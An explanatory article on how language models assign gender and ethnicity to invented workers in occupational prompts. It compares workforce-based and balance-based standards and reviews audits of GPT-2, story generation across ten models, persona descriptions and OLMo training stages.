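# Gender and ethnicity in language models' answers about occupations

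## The question and the two standards

When a user asks a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to invent an engineer, the reply usually describes a particular person. In English, the person's first name and pronouns usually indicate a gender, and a surname such as Nguyen, Garcia or O'Brien suggests an ethnicity, though the user specified neither. A writer can avoid the choice for a sentence or two by using "they" or a bare job title, but many requests call for these details. A product designer, for example, may want a persona, an invented person with a name, age, gender and ethnicity who represents future customers.

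An occupational prompt, such as "Name a nurse for my story" or "Recommend an author", names a job or field but leaves open the gender and ethnicity of the person in the answer. Over many answers, the model's choices form a distribution, and people disagree about what that distribution should look like. Some think it should match the makeup of the people who do the job. Others think it should represent groups equally, or in proportion to their share of the whole population, regardless of who does the job today.

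### One answer and a thousand answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around the model picks one and adds it to the text. After "The engineer's name is", a model might give 4% to "James", 3% to "Maria" and small probabilities to thousands of other names. Once "Maria" is in the text, the model is nearly certain to call the engineer "she", so a single random pick often determines the engineer's gender.

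One answer therefore reveals very little about whether a model's answers are lopsided. A model that names the person Maria might produce women 5% of the time or every time. A single answer can still be objectionable in itself, for example if it dwells on Maria's looks but on her male colleague's work.

Ten answers are not much better. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 15% women among engineers, the US figure for 2023. A model that produced a woman with exactly that probability would still give ten men in a row about one time in five, since 0.85 to the tenth power is about 0.20. A thousand answers are much more informative. The expected number of women is 150, and the count would fall between 128 and 172 in about 95 of 100 such batches. The chance of no women is less than one in 10 to the 70th power.

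The thousand answers have to be separate, however. Within one conversation, a model that has just described James may describe Maria next for variety. To prevent this, Van der Linden and colleagues sent each request in its own context window (the text a model processes when it answers).

### The likeliest engineer and the faithful sample

The base rate is a group's share of the real people in question, here 15% for women among engineers. Two models could both estimate it correctly and still behave very differently. One always gives the most likely answer, so it names a man every time. The other samples in proportion to the base rate and names a woman 15 times in 100. Both "reflect" the base rate, so that word doesn't specify which behavior is meant.

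Both standards have merit. When guessing the gender of one unknown engineer, always answering "man" would be right 85% of the time. Answering "woman" at random in 15% of cases would be right only 74.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). Always giving the likeliest answer is therefore better for guessing about one person, but it describes the profession much less accurately because it leaves out the women. Van der Linden and colleagues call this behavior modal, meaning that a model gives the same gender or ethnicity for a job nearly every time. They call varying the answers to match the profession's makeup distributional.

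Always giving the most likely gender or ethnicity distorts an occupation's makeup most when the occupation is nearly evenly split. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, women were 42.9% of US lawyers and 56.5% of secondary school teachers in 2025. A model that always gave the most likely gender would turn these figures into 0% and 100%. This is stereotype exaggeration, which makes a mostly male job seem more male than it is, or a mostly female job more female. Here it would happen even if the model had accurate information about the workforce. Similarly, software developers were 51.9% White and 39.8% Asian, so a model that always gave the most likely ethnicity would make every invented developer White.

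Faithful sampling requires probabilities that match the base rate and outputs drawn in proportion to those probabilities. A model can fail to meet either condition. Developers control the draw partly through a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at one, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Setting the temperature to one does not correct wrong probabilities. These can arise because a model learns from text, and the engineers portrayed in novels, news stories and web pages are not a random sample of engineers.

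### The workforce standard and the BLS figures

Under the workforce standard, a model's answers should include groups in the same proportions as the occupation does. If 15% is the right base rate for women in engineering, about 150 of every thousand engineers the model invents should be women.

For the United States, base rates usually come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that publishes employment data, including yearly shares of women and of ethnic groups in each occupation. These BLS figures are estimates based on the Current Population Survey, which the agency describes as a monthly sample survey of 60,000 eligible households. The Census Bureau conducts the interviews by telephone and in person. Nobody collected data for October 2025 because of the federal government shutdown, so the most recent BLS figures average the other eleven months, and the agency warns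 against strictly comparing them with other years.

Even with good data, the base rate depends on what "engineer" means. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics table for 2025, women were 10.1% of electrical engineers, 11.2% of mechanical engineers, 21.8% of civil engineers and 24.9% of chemical engineers. The table has no row for engineers as a whole, but the engineering specialties with published shares, weighted by employment, come to about 17% women. An auditor who used the broader group "architecture and engineering occupations", which also includes architects, drafters and technicians, would get 19.3%. Any of these figures is defensible, and a model that matched one would miss the others.

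Small occupations are a separate problem because the table has no percentages for jobs with fewer than about 50,000 workers. There is therefore no BLS base rate for actors, physicists or mathematicians. The table also lists women as 0.0% of the country's 121,000 brickmasons, blockmasons and stonemasons. This probably means that the survey reached few or none of the women in these jobs, so it would be odd to conclude that a model must never invent a female bricklayer.

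The BLS figures also describe only the United States, and a user in Lagos or Warsaw who asks for an engineer has not asked for an American one.

### Three meanings of balance

Under the balance standard, answers should show groups equally, or in proportion to their share of the whole population, regardless of who works in the occupation today. People who ask for "balanced" answers can mean at least three things.

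They may mean equal shares, with half women and half men in every job. They may mean population shares, so that each job has the same makeup as the country. Or they may mean that gender should not depend on the job, so that knowing whether the prompt named a nurse or an engineer would not help predict the gender of the person in the answer. Statisticians would call this no correlation between gender and occupation.

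For gender, equal shares and population shares are nearly the same, since women are about half of the population and were 47.1% of US workers in 2025. Requiring no correlation is weaker than requiring either. A model whose invented workers were 30% women in every job would meet this requirement, and so would a model that invented only men. Few people would call the second model balanced, so the requirement makes sense only alongside one about the overall share of women.

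For ethnicity, equal shares differ from the groups' actual shares of workers. The table below compares equal shares for four groups with the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures for all workers and for three occupations in 2025. Rows add up to more than 100% across the ethnic groups because Hispanic people may be of any race, as the BLS notes.

| Percent | Women | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
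|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| All US workers | 47.1 | 75.7 | 12.7 | 7.5 | 20.0 |
| Software developers | 20.3 | 51.9 | 5.4 | 39.8 | 6.1 |
| Registered nurses | 87.3 | 70.6 | 16.0 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 86.4 | 74.7 | 15.0 | 5.4 | 49.8 |

The figures for all workers leave out children and retired people, so they are not population shares, but they are close enough to show the size of the difference. Equal shares would give Asian people more than three times their share of all workers, and White people about a third of theirs. Equal shares also depend on which groups are listed. Adding American Indians as a fifth group lowers each group's target from 25% to 20%. Splitting "Asian" into Chinese, Indian, Filipino and Vietnamese sharply raises the combined target for Asian people. Population shares do not have this problem, because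 the subgroups' shares add up to the group's share.

Balance can also lower a minority's share. Asian people held 39.8% of software developer jobs, so equal shares would cut their share of the invented developers by more than a third, and shares of all workers would cut it by about four fifths. Either kind of balance would raise the share of Black developers. For housekeepers, equal shares would cut the Hispanic share by about half, and shares of all workers would cut it by about 60%. Many people would welcome that change as a break with a stereotype.

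The choice of standard can change which of two models does better. In the audit by van der Linden and colleagues, 78% of the engineers that Google's Gemini 2.5 invented were women. That is 63 percentage points above the workforce standard of 15% and 28 points above the balance standard of 50%. An imaginary model that invents only male engineers would miss the workforce standard by 15 points and the balance standard by 50. Judged only by distance, the all-male model is better than Gemini under the workforce standard and worse under the balance standard. Women are overrepresented in Gemini's answers under both standards, if the word means only that their share exceeds the share in a stated reference population and implies no judgment.

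### Reality, stereotype and balance in image search

The same dispute arose over search engines before chatbots were in wide use. In 2015 Kay, Matuszek and Munson compared Google's image results with the BLS figures in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. They downloaded the top 100 images for each of 96 job titles in July 2013, paid online workers to label the people as men or women, and kept the 45 occupations in which the labels were reliable and most images were usable. Women were slightly underrepresented in the images. For an occupation with 50% women, the researchers' statistical model predicted about 45% women in the images. The images also exaggerated stereotypes somewhat, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06).

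They then described three ways in which a search engine could present an occupation.

- In the stereotype model, the results exaggerate the real imbalance, or the company leaves an existing exaggeration alone. Participants in their experiments preferred results that fitted the stereotype, so users might be pleased. The cost is a less accurate idea of who does the job, and possibly narrower career ambitions.
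- In the reality model, the results match the BLS figures. For Google in 2013 this would have been a small correction, with little effect on how good the results seemed.
- In the balanced model, the proportions are "equal or closer to equal". Kay and colleagues expected lower ratings at first, and thought that they might recover as people came to see the occupations differently.

They declined to recommend any of the three. The reality model is the same as the workforce standard. The balanced model is looser than the balance standard because "closer to equal" sets no target, so raising women from 15% to 35% of the engineers would qualify. Hardly anyone defends the stereotype model as an ideal, but a language model that always gives the most likely answer will end up matching it even if nobody chose it.

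A page of image search results shows many people at once, so a user can see the mixture. Someone who asks a chatbot for an engineer gets one person, and only someone who collects many answers can see the proportions. Even if a company adopted the balanced model, a given user would still see one man or one woman.

Van der Linden and colleagues later extended the typology to five patterns for invented people. They kept reality and stereotype exaggeration, and added stereotype reduction (lopsided jobs look more even than they are), overrepresentation of a group across all jobs, and underrepresentation of a group across all jobs. They measure everything against the BLS figures, which they treat as a description of a labor market with a history of discrimination, not as the ideal.

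### Portrayal and decisions

The word "bias" covers two kinds of harm that call for different tests. In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) distinguish representational harm, which lies in how a group is portrayed, from allocational harm, which arises when a system helps to decide who gets something, such as a job. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, prompts that mentioned a person and let it supply the occupation. Eight jobs made up half of the completions for "The woman works as a", compared with sixteen for "The man works as a". Women were babysitters, maids and social workers more often than men were. These differences concern portrayal, but they would also affect allocation if an employer used such a model to screen applications and its association of women with care work influenced who seemed suitable for an engineering post.

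Neither the workforce standard nor the balance standard is useful as a rule for that employer, because both apply when a request leaves the person unspecified, and an employer is assessing a particular applicant with a CV. For example, the fact that 15% of engineers are women is no reason to rate a female engineer lower.

Recommendations fall somewhere in between. An invented engineer can't benefit from a chatbot's answer, but a real author it recommends to a million people may sell more books, and the authors it leaves out may sell fewer.

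## Story characters in 106 occupations

Researchers were studying how language models pair genders with jobs before chatbots were common. One early large audit gave the model a person's gender and had it supply the job, the reverse of prompts that give the occupation.

### Jobs given gender, and gender given a job

Kirk and colleagues collected 396,000 completions from GPT-2 for their 2021 audit. About half continued openings such as "The woman works as a", often with a word for ethnicity, religion, sexuality or politics before "woman" or "man". The rest began with one of 200 first names. The researchers chose the smallest version of GPT-2 because it was the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in May 2021.

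These completions give the probability of a job given a gender. An occupational prompt concerns the reverse, the probability of a gender given a job, and the two can be very different. About 4% of American working women are nurses, by Kirk and colleagues' count, yet women were 87.3% of registered nurses in the BLS figures for 2025. Bayes' theorem connects the two numbers:

P(woman | nurse) = P(nurse | woman) × P(woman) ÷ [P(nurse | woman) × P(woman) + P(nurse | man) × P(man)]

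In a group of 10,000 US workers, 4,710 of them women, suppose that 4% of the women and 0.52% of the men are nurses. The group then has about 188 female nurses and 28 male nurses, so women are 87% of the nurses.

GPT-2 gave "nurse" as the job for 11% of women, almost three times the real rate. If it had overstated the rate for men by the same factor, women would still have been 87% of its nurses. A model can therefore assign nursing to far too many women and still get the gender mix of nurses right.

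To get from one kind of probability to the other, Kirk and colleagues had to correct for having sent equal numbers of prompts about men and women. They multiplied the women's results by 0.94 and the men's by 1.06, which restored the real proportions of the 2019 workforce. They then matched 44 of GPT-2's 50 most frequent job titles to official US data and compared the two sets of shares with Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It checks, for every pair of jobs, whether both rankings put the same job higher:

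tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. For women, GPT-2 scored 0.628 against the US data. Ignoring ties, this means GPT-2 put about 81% of the pairs of occupations in the same order as the US data.

The jobs GPT-2 assigned were also somewhat less segregated by gender than real ones. On average, it overstated women's share by 8.7 percentage points in jobs where they held under 25% of positions, and understated it by 6.5 points where they held over 75%. Exceptions included couriers (too few women) and social workers (too many). Kirk and colleagues suggested that people may write more about unusual cases, such as male secretaries and female plumbers, which would make them disproportionately common in news stories and social media posts.

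The range of jobs was more distorted. GPT-2 gave 41% of its women one of its five most common jobs for women, while the five most common real ones employ 17% of American working women. For men the figures were 24% and 14%. Waitresses made up 14% of GPT-2's women, though part of that excess arises because the word "waitress" can only describe a woman. XLNet, the second most downloaded text generator, had a similar pattern, with six jobs covering half of its answers for women and nine covering half of those for men.

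Kirk and colleagues thought it clear that models should not make occupational segregation worse, but they left open whether models should "reflect or correct for" existing inequality. Models that reflect it would meet the workforce standard. Correcting for it means moving toward balance, but they did not say how far.

The method cannot show whether GPT-2 picks one gender more often overall. Half of the prompts were about women, and the rescaling fixed women's share of the imagined workforce at 47%, whatever GPT-2 wrote. A researcher has to leave gender out of the prompt to find out which gender a model picks.

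### Ten models and 79,500 stories

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening and setting of a story, including the full name of a main character with a given job. The prompt did not mention gender. Six of the models were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Flash-8B, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash. The other four were smaller models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

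Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 jobs, or 7,950 in all, at its default settings and with a new conversation for every story. The researchers used software to classify each character's gender from the name, and its labels matched their own in 98.77% of a sample of 3,000 stories. The totals across jobs are much more precise than the figures for one job in one model, which rest on only 75 stories. If the true share of women for a job were 50%, the share in 75 stories would typically fall between 39% and 61%.

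Women made up between 65% and more than 80% of the characters in most models. At least 80% of the characters were female in 35 jobs, and at least 80% were male in only 5. In every model, the median job had under 20% men, so more than half of the 106 jobs had over 80% female characters. The figure of 35 therefore probably counts only jobs in which all ten models reached 80%.

The median also indicates how the women were distributed across jobs. A model with 65% women overall had 35% men, but its median job had under 20% men, so the men must have been concentrated in a minority of jobs. The model made most jobs overwhelmingly female and left some of the others heavily male, which is closer to modal output than to a general rise in the share of women.

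Lawyer was among the occupations for which the models often made most characters women. If a model makes 80% of its lawyers women, that share is 37 percentage points above the workforce standard of 42.9% and 30 points above an equal split.

### More women in the same order

In the title *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, "More Women" refers to the overall share of women across jobs, and "Same Stereotypes" refers to how the jobs rank by gender share. Chen and colleagues measured the ranking with Kendall's tau and the overall share with an average deviation. The average deviation is the male share in the stories minus the real male share, averaged over all 106 jobs. A negative value means that the stories underrepresent men on average.

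The example below shows how the two can differ. Its first column of figures gives rounded BLS shares for 2025, and the other two columns give figures for hypothetical models.

| Percent women | BLS figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineers | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| Software developers | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| Lawyers | 43 | 80 | 40 |
| Secondary school teachers | 57 | 90 | 73 |
| Registered nurses | 87 | 99 | 99 |

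Model A raises the share of women in every job, by 27.4 points on average, so its average deviation is −27.4 points. Yet all ten pairs of jobs remain in their real order, so tau is 1. If 92% of its lawyers were women instead of 80%, lawyers would have a higher share of women than teachers. Only nine of the ten pairs would then be in their real order, and tau would fall to 0.8.

Model B exaggerates stereotypes. Its stories have no female electrical engineers and almost no male nurses. But its errors cancel out, so the average deviation is exactly zero and tau is again 1, the same values a perfectly accurate model would get. Averaging the absolute errors would reveal the problem, since Model B is off by an average of 11.2 points per job. The results of Chen and colleagues therefore show that women's overall share rose and that the order of the jobs largely stayed the same, but these two measures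 don't show how much more lopsided particular jobs became.

### Stereotypes or the workforce

Chen and colleagues also claimed that the order of jobs in the stories follows people's stereotypes more closely than it follows the labor market. They measured stereotypes with ratings from *Comprehending Pronouns* (2003), in which Kennison and Trofe had people rate the gender stereotypes of 405 nouns and noun compounds. Kennison and Trofe then used the most strongly stereotyped ones to show that readers slow down when a "he" or "she" clashes with a word such as "secretary". Chen and colleagues could match the stereotype ratings to 2023 BLS data for 106 jobs.

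| Model | Average deviation from BLS, in points | Tau with BLS | Tau with ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −14.0 | 0.664 | 0.741 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −17.2 | 0.616 | 0.720 | 0.104 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −17.5 | 0.337 | 0.456 | 0.119 |
| GPT-4o | −19.0 | 0.538 | 0.567 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −19.5 | 0.538 | 0.636 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −20.0 | 0.635 | 0.698 | 0.062 |
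| GPT-4o mini | −21.8 | 0.594 | 0.671 | 0.077 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −22.5 | 0.552 | 0.636 | 0.084 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −28.4 | 0.613 | 0.692 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | −29.2 | 0.558 | 0.637 | 0.079 |

Tau is higher for the ratings than for the other benchmark in all ten rows, but some of the margins are small. The 106 jobs form 5,565 pairs. Ignoring ties, GPT-4o's difference of 0.029 means that its ordering agrees with the ratings on about 80 more pairs, or 1.5%, than with the other benchmark. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the difference is about 330 pairs, or 6%. Chen and colleagues reported that every tau was significantly above zero, but they did not test whether the two taus for each model differ from each other. The ten results are also not independent, because all the models were tested on the same jobs and against the same two benchmarks, and several of the models are closely related. A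 flaw in either benchmark would shift all ten rows in the same direction.

The BLS column may have such a flaw, because the BLS often groups jobs that the ratings keep apart. For example, "writer" and "author" have separate ratings but share the BLS category "writers and authors". Chen and colleagues kept the finer titles, so several jobs received the same BLS figure, and some of those figures describe a broader group than the job in the prompt. The people who rated "author" and the models that wrote about an author at least responded to the same word.

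Mismatched job categories can make people look badly informed about the workforce, and they could do the same to a language model. In *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015) compared people's estimates of the share of women in various roles with real shares, mostly from UK government statistics. The correlation was 0.755 over all 290 roles, 0.849 for the 205 with sound data, and only 0.273 for the 85 whose data they considered questionable, mostly because the official category was too broad or the title appeared in too many categories. "Manager", for example, occurred in 1,336 official job descriptions.

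The high correlation for the sound data makes it hard to tell whether a model follows stereotypes or reality. If the two rank jobs in nearly the same order, a model that follows one will also follow the other. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, also found a high correlation, 0.95, between BLS data and the impressions of 30 Americans, though for just 12 jobs. Only jobs on which perception and reality disagree can separate the two explanations, and good examples are scarce. Garnham and colleagues found seven roles for which people's estimates were off by more than 50 points, but only one of them, barber, had sound data.

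The ratings also date from 2003, two decades before the models. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, they match the stories better than recent statistics do. This may be partly because the ratings describe the jobs of their time fairly well, and models learn from text written over many years, much of it about the workforce of earlier decades. Comparing the stories with BLS data from around 2003 would help to test this explanation.

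In *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, Gygax, Garnham and Doehren (2016) warned against inferring a cause from the match between perceived and real gender shares, and the warning applies to models too. The stories clearly kept much of the familiar ordering of jobs by gender, but it is much less certain whether the models took that ordering from stereotypes or from the workforce.

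### GPT-2 XL and other audits of stories

Chen and colleagues attributed the surplus of women to post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. As evidence, they compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, which dates from before such training was common. Men were the main characters in 82.0% of GPT-2 XL's stories.

This is weak evidence about post-training, because the models differ in almost every other way too. GPT-2 XL came out in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on a different, much smaller body of text. It also continues text instead of following requests, so a prompt that asks for a story is a different task for it. A fair test would compare one model before and after post-training. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), the base model already gave women more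 than their BLS share in nearly all of 84 jobs.

Other story audits agree more on the direction of the gender gap, usually a surplus of women, than on its size. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories, describes earlier work by Spillner in which ChatGPT's stories had too many women in typically female fields and in some typically male ones. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) covered 25 jobs and reported a gap of only about 2% between the genders, with women usually the larger group.

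Part of that contrast may come from how the researchers collected the stories. With the paper's own method for reducing bias, Claude produced exactly 12 women and 12 men in 21 of the 25 jobs. If each character were independently as likely to be a woman as a man, a job would have an exact split only about 16% of the time, so 21 such splits are very unlikely to come from independent stories. The model, or the procedure around it, was probably balancing the genders across a set of stories. Chen and colleagues used separate conversations, which prevented such balancing.

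The gender of characters also depends on language and format. Kazemi and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.1, on 12 jobs and 10 household tasks in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. When they asked directly who usually does a job or task, the models' answers roughly matched those of local people. When they asked for a video, podcast, film or image about someone doing it, the protagonists shifted toward men in six of the eight models. The shift was clear in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but for India, Kenya and Nigeria it was much smaller and not statistically significant when the prompt was in English. The study compared protagonists with each model's own direct answers rather than with BLS figures, so its result does not contradict that of Chen and colleagues. But a surplus of women in English short stories is a poor guide to what a model will write for a film in Hindi.

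### More women, described differently

Both standards only count people, so a model could invent exactly 15% or exactly 50% female engineers and still describe them in a way it never describes the men. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) examined both the numbers and the descriptions. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70b write personas and short biographies for 63 jobs, and inferred each person's gender from pronouns and titles such as "Mr." and "Ms.".

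Their counts resemble those of Chen and colleagues. For most jobs, the texts contained more women than men, and women's share was higher than in the BLS figures for 2024. The surplus of women was larger in GPT-4o-mini and Llama than in GPT-3.5. Women's share did not fall in jobs that are already mostly female, which it would have done if the developers had been aiming for equal shares. Non-binary people were absent from the GPT-3.5 and Llama texts, and from the GPT-4o-mini texts for 35 of the 63 jobs.

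To compare the descriptions, the researchers kept generating texts until they had at least 100 women and 100 men for each job and prompt, which took about 1,000 texts on average. They picked out the words that were significantly more common for one gender. Then they ran the prompts again with the gender stated ("a persona of an engineer who is a woman") and extracted the typical words from those texts too.

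Finally, the researchers measured which of these reference lists the unprompted words resembled. Each word has an embedding, a set of numbers that places it near words with similar uses. The researchers measured the distance from each word in the unprompted women's list to the nearest word in a reference list, then averaged these distances. The score is the average distance to the list for stated women minus the average distance to the list for stated men, so a negative score means the words are closer to the women's list. The researchers had already removed pronouns because they would have made the comparison trivial.

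For every job and model the researchers could test, women whose gender the prompt left open scored closer to women whose gender it stated, and the same pattern held for men. Among GPT-4o-mini's engineers, for example, "empowered" and "young" were typical of the women, and "startup" and "technical" of the men. Across many jobs, words related to empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration, diversity and advocacy were associated with women, and words related to sports with men. One group of words contained "woman" and "female", but no matching group identified characters as men, which suggests that men were the default in these texts.

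A significant difference can be small, and the scores alone do not establish harm. Mickel and colleagues drew on sociology to argue that the differences are harmful. For instance, they held that constant talk of inspiring women presents success as a matter of individual effort and draws attention away from obstacles, and that linking women with diversity work places the burden of fixing institutions on them. Readers who consider "inspiring" a compliment may disagree, though almost anyone would recognize the link between women and empathy as a familiar stereotype. The method excluded jobs in which either gender made up less than 10% of a model's texts, so it does not cover the jobs with the greatest gender imbalance.

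The resemblance to the gender-specified texts was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5, even though the newer model wrote about more women. Mickel and colleagues could not say why because OpenAI had not disclosed enough about how it trained GPT-4o-mini.

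## Where the shift towards women arises in training

Chen and colleagues believed that post-training caused the surplus of women. The best way to check this is to follow a single model through its training, as Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak did in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. The Allen Institute for AI, which built OLMo 3, published the model's training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each stage.

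### Four checkpoints and 9,600 narratives

The study covers four successive checkpoints:

- The base model has learned to predict the next token in about six trillion tokens of text, such as web pages and academic papers.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to imitate good answers to about two million requests.
- Preference optimization takes pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.
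- Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has the model attempt problems, for example in mathematics and programming, and reinforces the attempts that pass an automatic check.

Each prompt named one of 15 jobs, from secretary to carpenter, and stated whether the worker had attended university. The instructions were to write a narrative of up to 300 words and fill in any missing details, with name, gender and ethnicity listed as examples. The researchers ran every prompt 20 times for each combination of four checkpoints and four temperatures between 0.2 and 1.0, producing 9,600 narratives.

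Another language model, Flan-T5-XL, then classified the worker in each narrative as male, female or neither. The researchers checked this classifier on 9,600 further narratives whose prompts stated the worker's gender. It gave the stated gender for 90.5% of them, the other gender for 5.5% and neither for 4.0%. Counting pronouns would have worked less well, because 15.9% of these narratives were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. If the classifier's mistakes fell equally on men and women, they would pull every share toward 50% and make the checkpoints look more alike than they are.

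### What an odds ratio of 3.14 means

The researchers estimated the effect of each stage with a logistic regression, which holds the job, education level and temperature constant and gives results as odds ratios. The odds of a female character are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man, so if 40% of characters are women, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67.

Compared with the base model, the odds of a woman in the narratives were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning (95% confidence interval 1.72 to 3.11), 2.77 times as high after preference optimization (1.65 to 4.65) and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning (2.14 to 4.62). For a job with 40% women in the base model's narratives, the odds would rise from 0.67 to about 2.09 (0.67 × 3.14) after reinforcement learning, which is a share of about 68% women (2.09 ÷ 3.09). The table applies the three ratios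 to imaginary jobs with different starting points.

| Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% women | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 40% women | 61% | 65% | 68% |
| 80% women | 90% | 92% | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 73% of the total shift towards women on a logarithmic scale. The later increases are less certain, because each estimate is relative to the base model, not to the stage before it, and the three intervals overlap widely.

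The job affected the share of women far more than the training stage did. The odds that a character was a woman were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, but only 0.016 times as high for mechanics and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. If 80% of the invented artists were women, about 6% of the mechanics and 2% of the carpenters would be. Mechanics and carpenters stayed overwhelmingly male. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, the share of women was higher in the narratives than in the BLS figures, and the gap widened with each stage.

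A university education roughly doubled the odds of a woman (odds ratio 2.03), which would raise a 40% share to 58%. Each standard deviation increase in temperature multiplied the odds by 0.71, which comes to about 0.39 over the full range from 0.2 to 1.0. A job with 70% women at the lowest temperature would therefore have about 48% at the highest, so two audits of the same model could find a large majority of women or a nearly even split, depending on the temperature.

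### Did the developers overcorrect?

Chen and colleagues suggested that developers had tried to compensate for the scarcity of women in training data and had overcorrected. Google, for example, deliberately tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people. For OLMo 3, the results support part of the explanation, since women's share rose in post-training, but they don't show that the surplus began there or that anyone intended it.

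The base model already had a surplus of women in nearly all of the 84 jobs from which Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15, and the later stages of training enlarged it.

However, OLMo 3's base model had learned from more than ordinary human writing. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olmo 3* that the institute added collections of requests and answers toward the end of base training to prepare the model for post-training. It also added text that GPT-4.1 and other assistants had written or rewritten. Some of the base model's surplus could have come from these assistants, which had already been post-trained. The finding about the 84 jobs therefore doesn't rule out overcorrection in the other assistants' post-training.

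The fine-tuning data also show little sign of a deliberate push towards women. They contain 7.7% more female words (such as "she", "mother" and "Mrs.") than male ones (2,412,130 against 2,239,724), but mentions of most of the 15 jobs leaned male. The model is unlikely to have more than doubled the odds of a woman simply by copying these proportions. Ettinger and colleagues sort the sources of the fine-tuning requests into categories such as chat, mathematics, code and safety, and none concerns gender or diversity.

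But the audit of the fine-tuning data could have missed the relevant examples. Gadhia and colleagues labelled the gender of each job mention using the text of users' requests, while fine-tuning teaches a model to write the answers. The word counts cover the whole collection, including words like "king" and "Mr." A model would learn which gender to choose mainly from answers that introduce a worker whose gender the request didn't specify. There may be few of these answers, and they could be mostly about women even if the whole collection is nearly balanced.

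The audit also covered only one of two rounds of fine-tuning. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the institute fine-tuned the chat version of OLMo 3 from a checkpoint that had already been trained on more than two million examples of step-by-step reasoning, not directly from the base model. The odds ratio of 2.31 therefore includes the effects of both rounds.

### An earlier OLMo and a Llama model

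In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) had already followed the first generation of OLMo from its pretraining text to its final version. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 jobs and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the job. Only 28 of the jobs appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then collected over three million answers from the base model, a fine-tuned version, and a version with both fine-tuning and preference optimization.

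In the older generation of OLMo, women's share in the base model's answers was on average 8.5 percentage points below their share in the pretraining text. It rose to 10.5 points above after fine-tuning and 27.1 points above after preference optimization. The newer base model already overrepresented women, and their share rose further at each of the next two stages.

In the older model's fine-tuning data, 61% of the gendered words around job titles were male and 39% were female. Thaler and colleagues argued that these data could still have raised women's share because they were more balanced than the pretraining text. That could happen if fine-tuning pulled the model toward the new proportions, but it can't explain why women were overrepresented in most jobs in the final version.

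*SPAGBias* (2026), a study of the genders that models associate with places, provides some evidence from another family of models. It found that Meta's Llama 3 8B strongly favored men in every setting before instruction tuning and leaned toward women in some settings afterward. The study did not test jobs, and this model is about as small as OLMo 3 7B. It is unknown whether much larger commercial models change in the same way at the same stages.

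The choice of jobs is another limitation of the OLMo 3 study. Gadhia and colleagues chose the 15 jobs partly by looking at the base model's answers. They included jobs that are mostly male in reality but mostly female in those answers, and had no group for the reverse. This may exaggerate the surplus of women over the BLS figures, though the 84 candidate jobs also showed a surplus. The selection is less of a problem for the odds ratios between stages, because every checkpoint wrote about the same jobs.

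### Explanations that remain

Part of the apparent effect of fine-tuning may come from the prompts. The base model can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave it an unfinished text ending in words such as "The carpenter is", and gave the later checkpoints an instruction instead. Thaler and colleagues also changed the prompts between the base model and the fine-tuned versions. Giving the unfinished text to all four OLMo 3 checkpoints would show how much of the 2.31 is due to wording. The later steps don't involve this change of prompt, so the older model's rise from 10.5 to 27.1 points is better evidence of a training effect than the jump before it, which looks larger.

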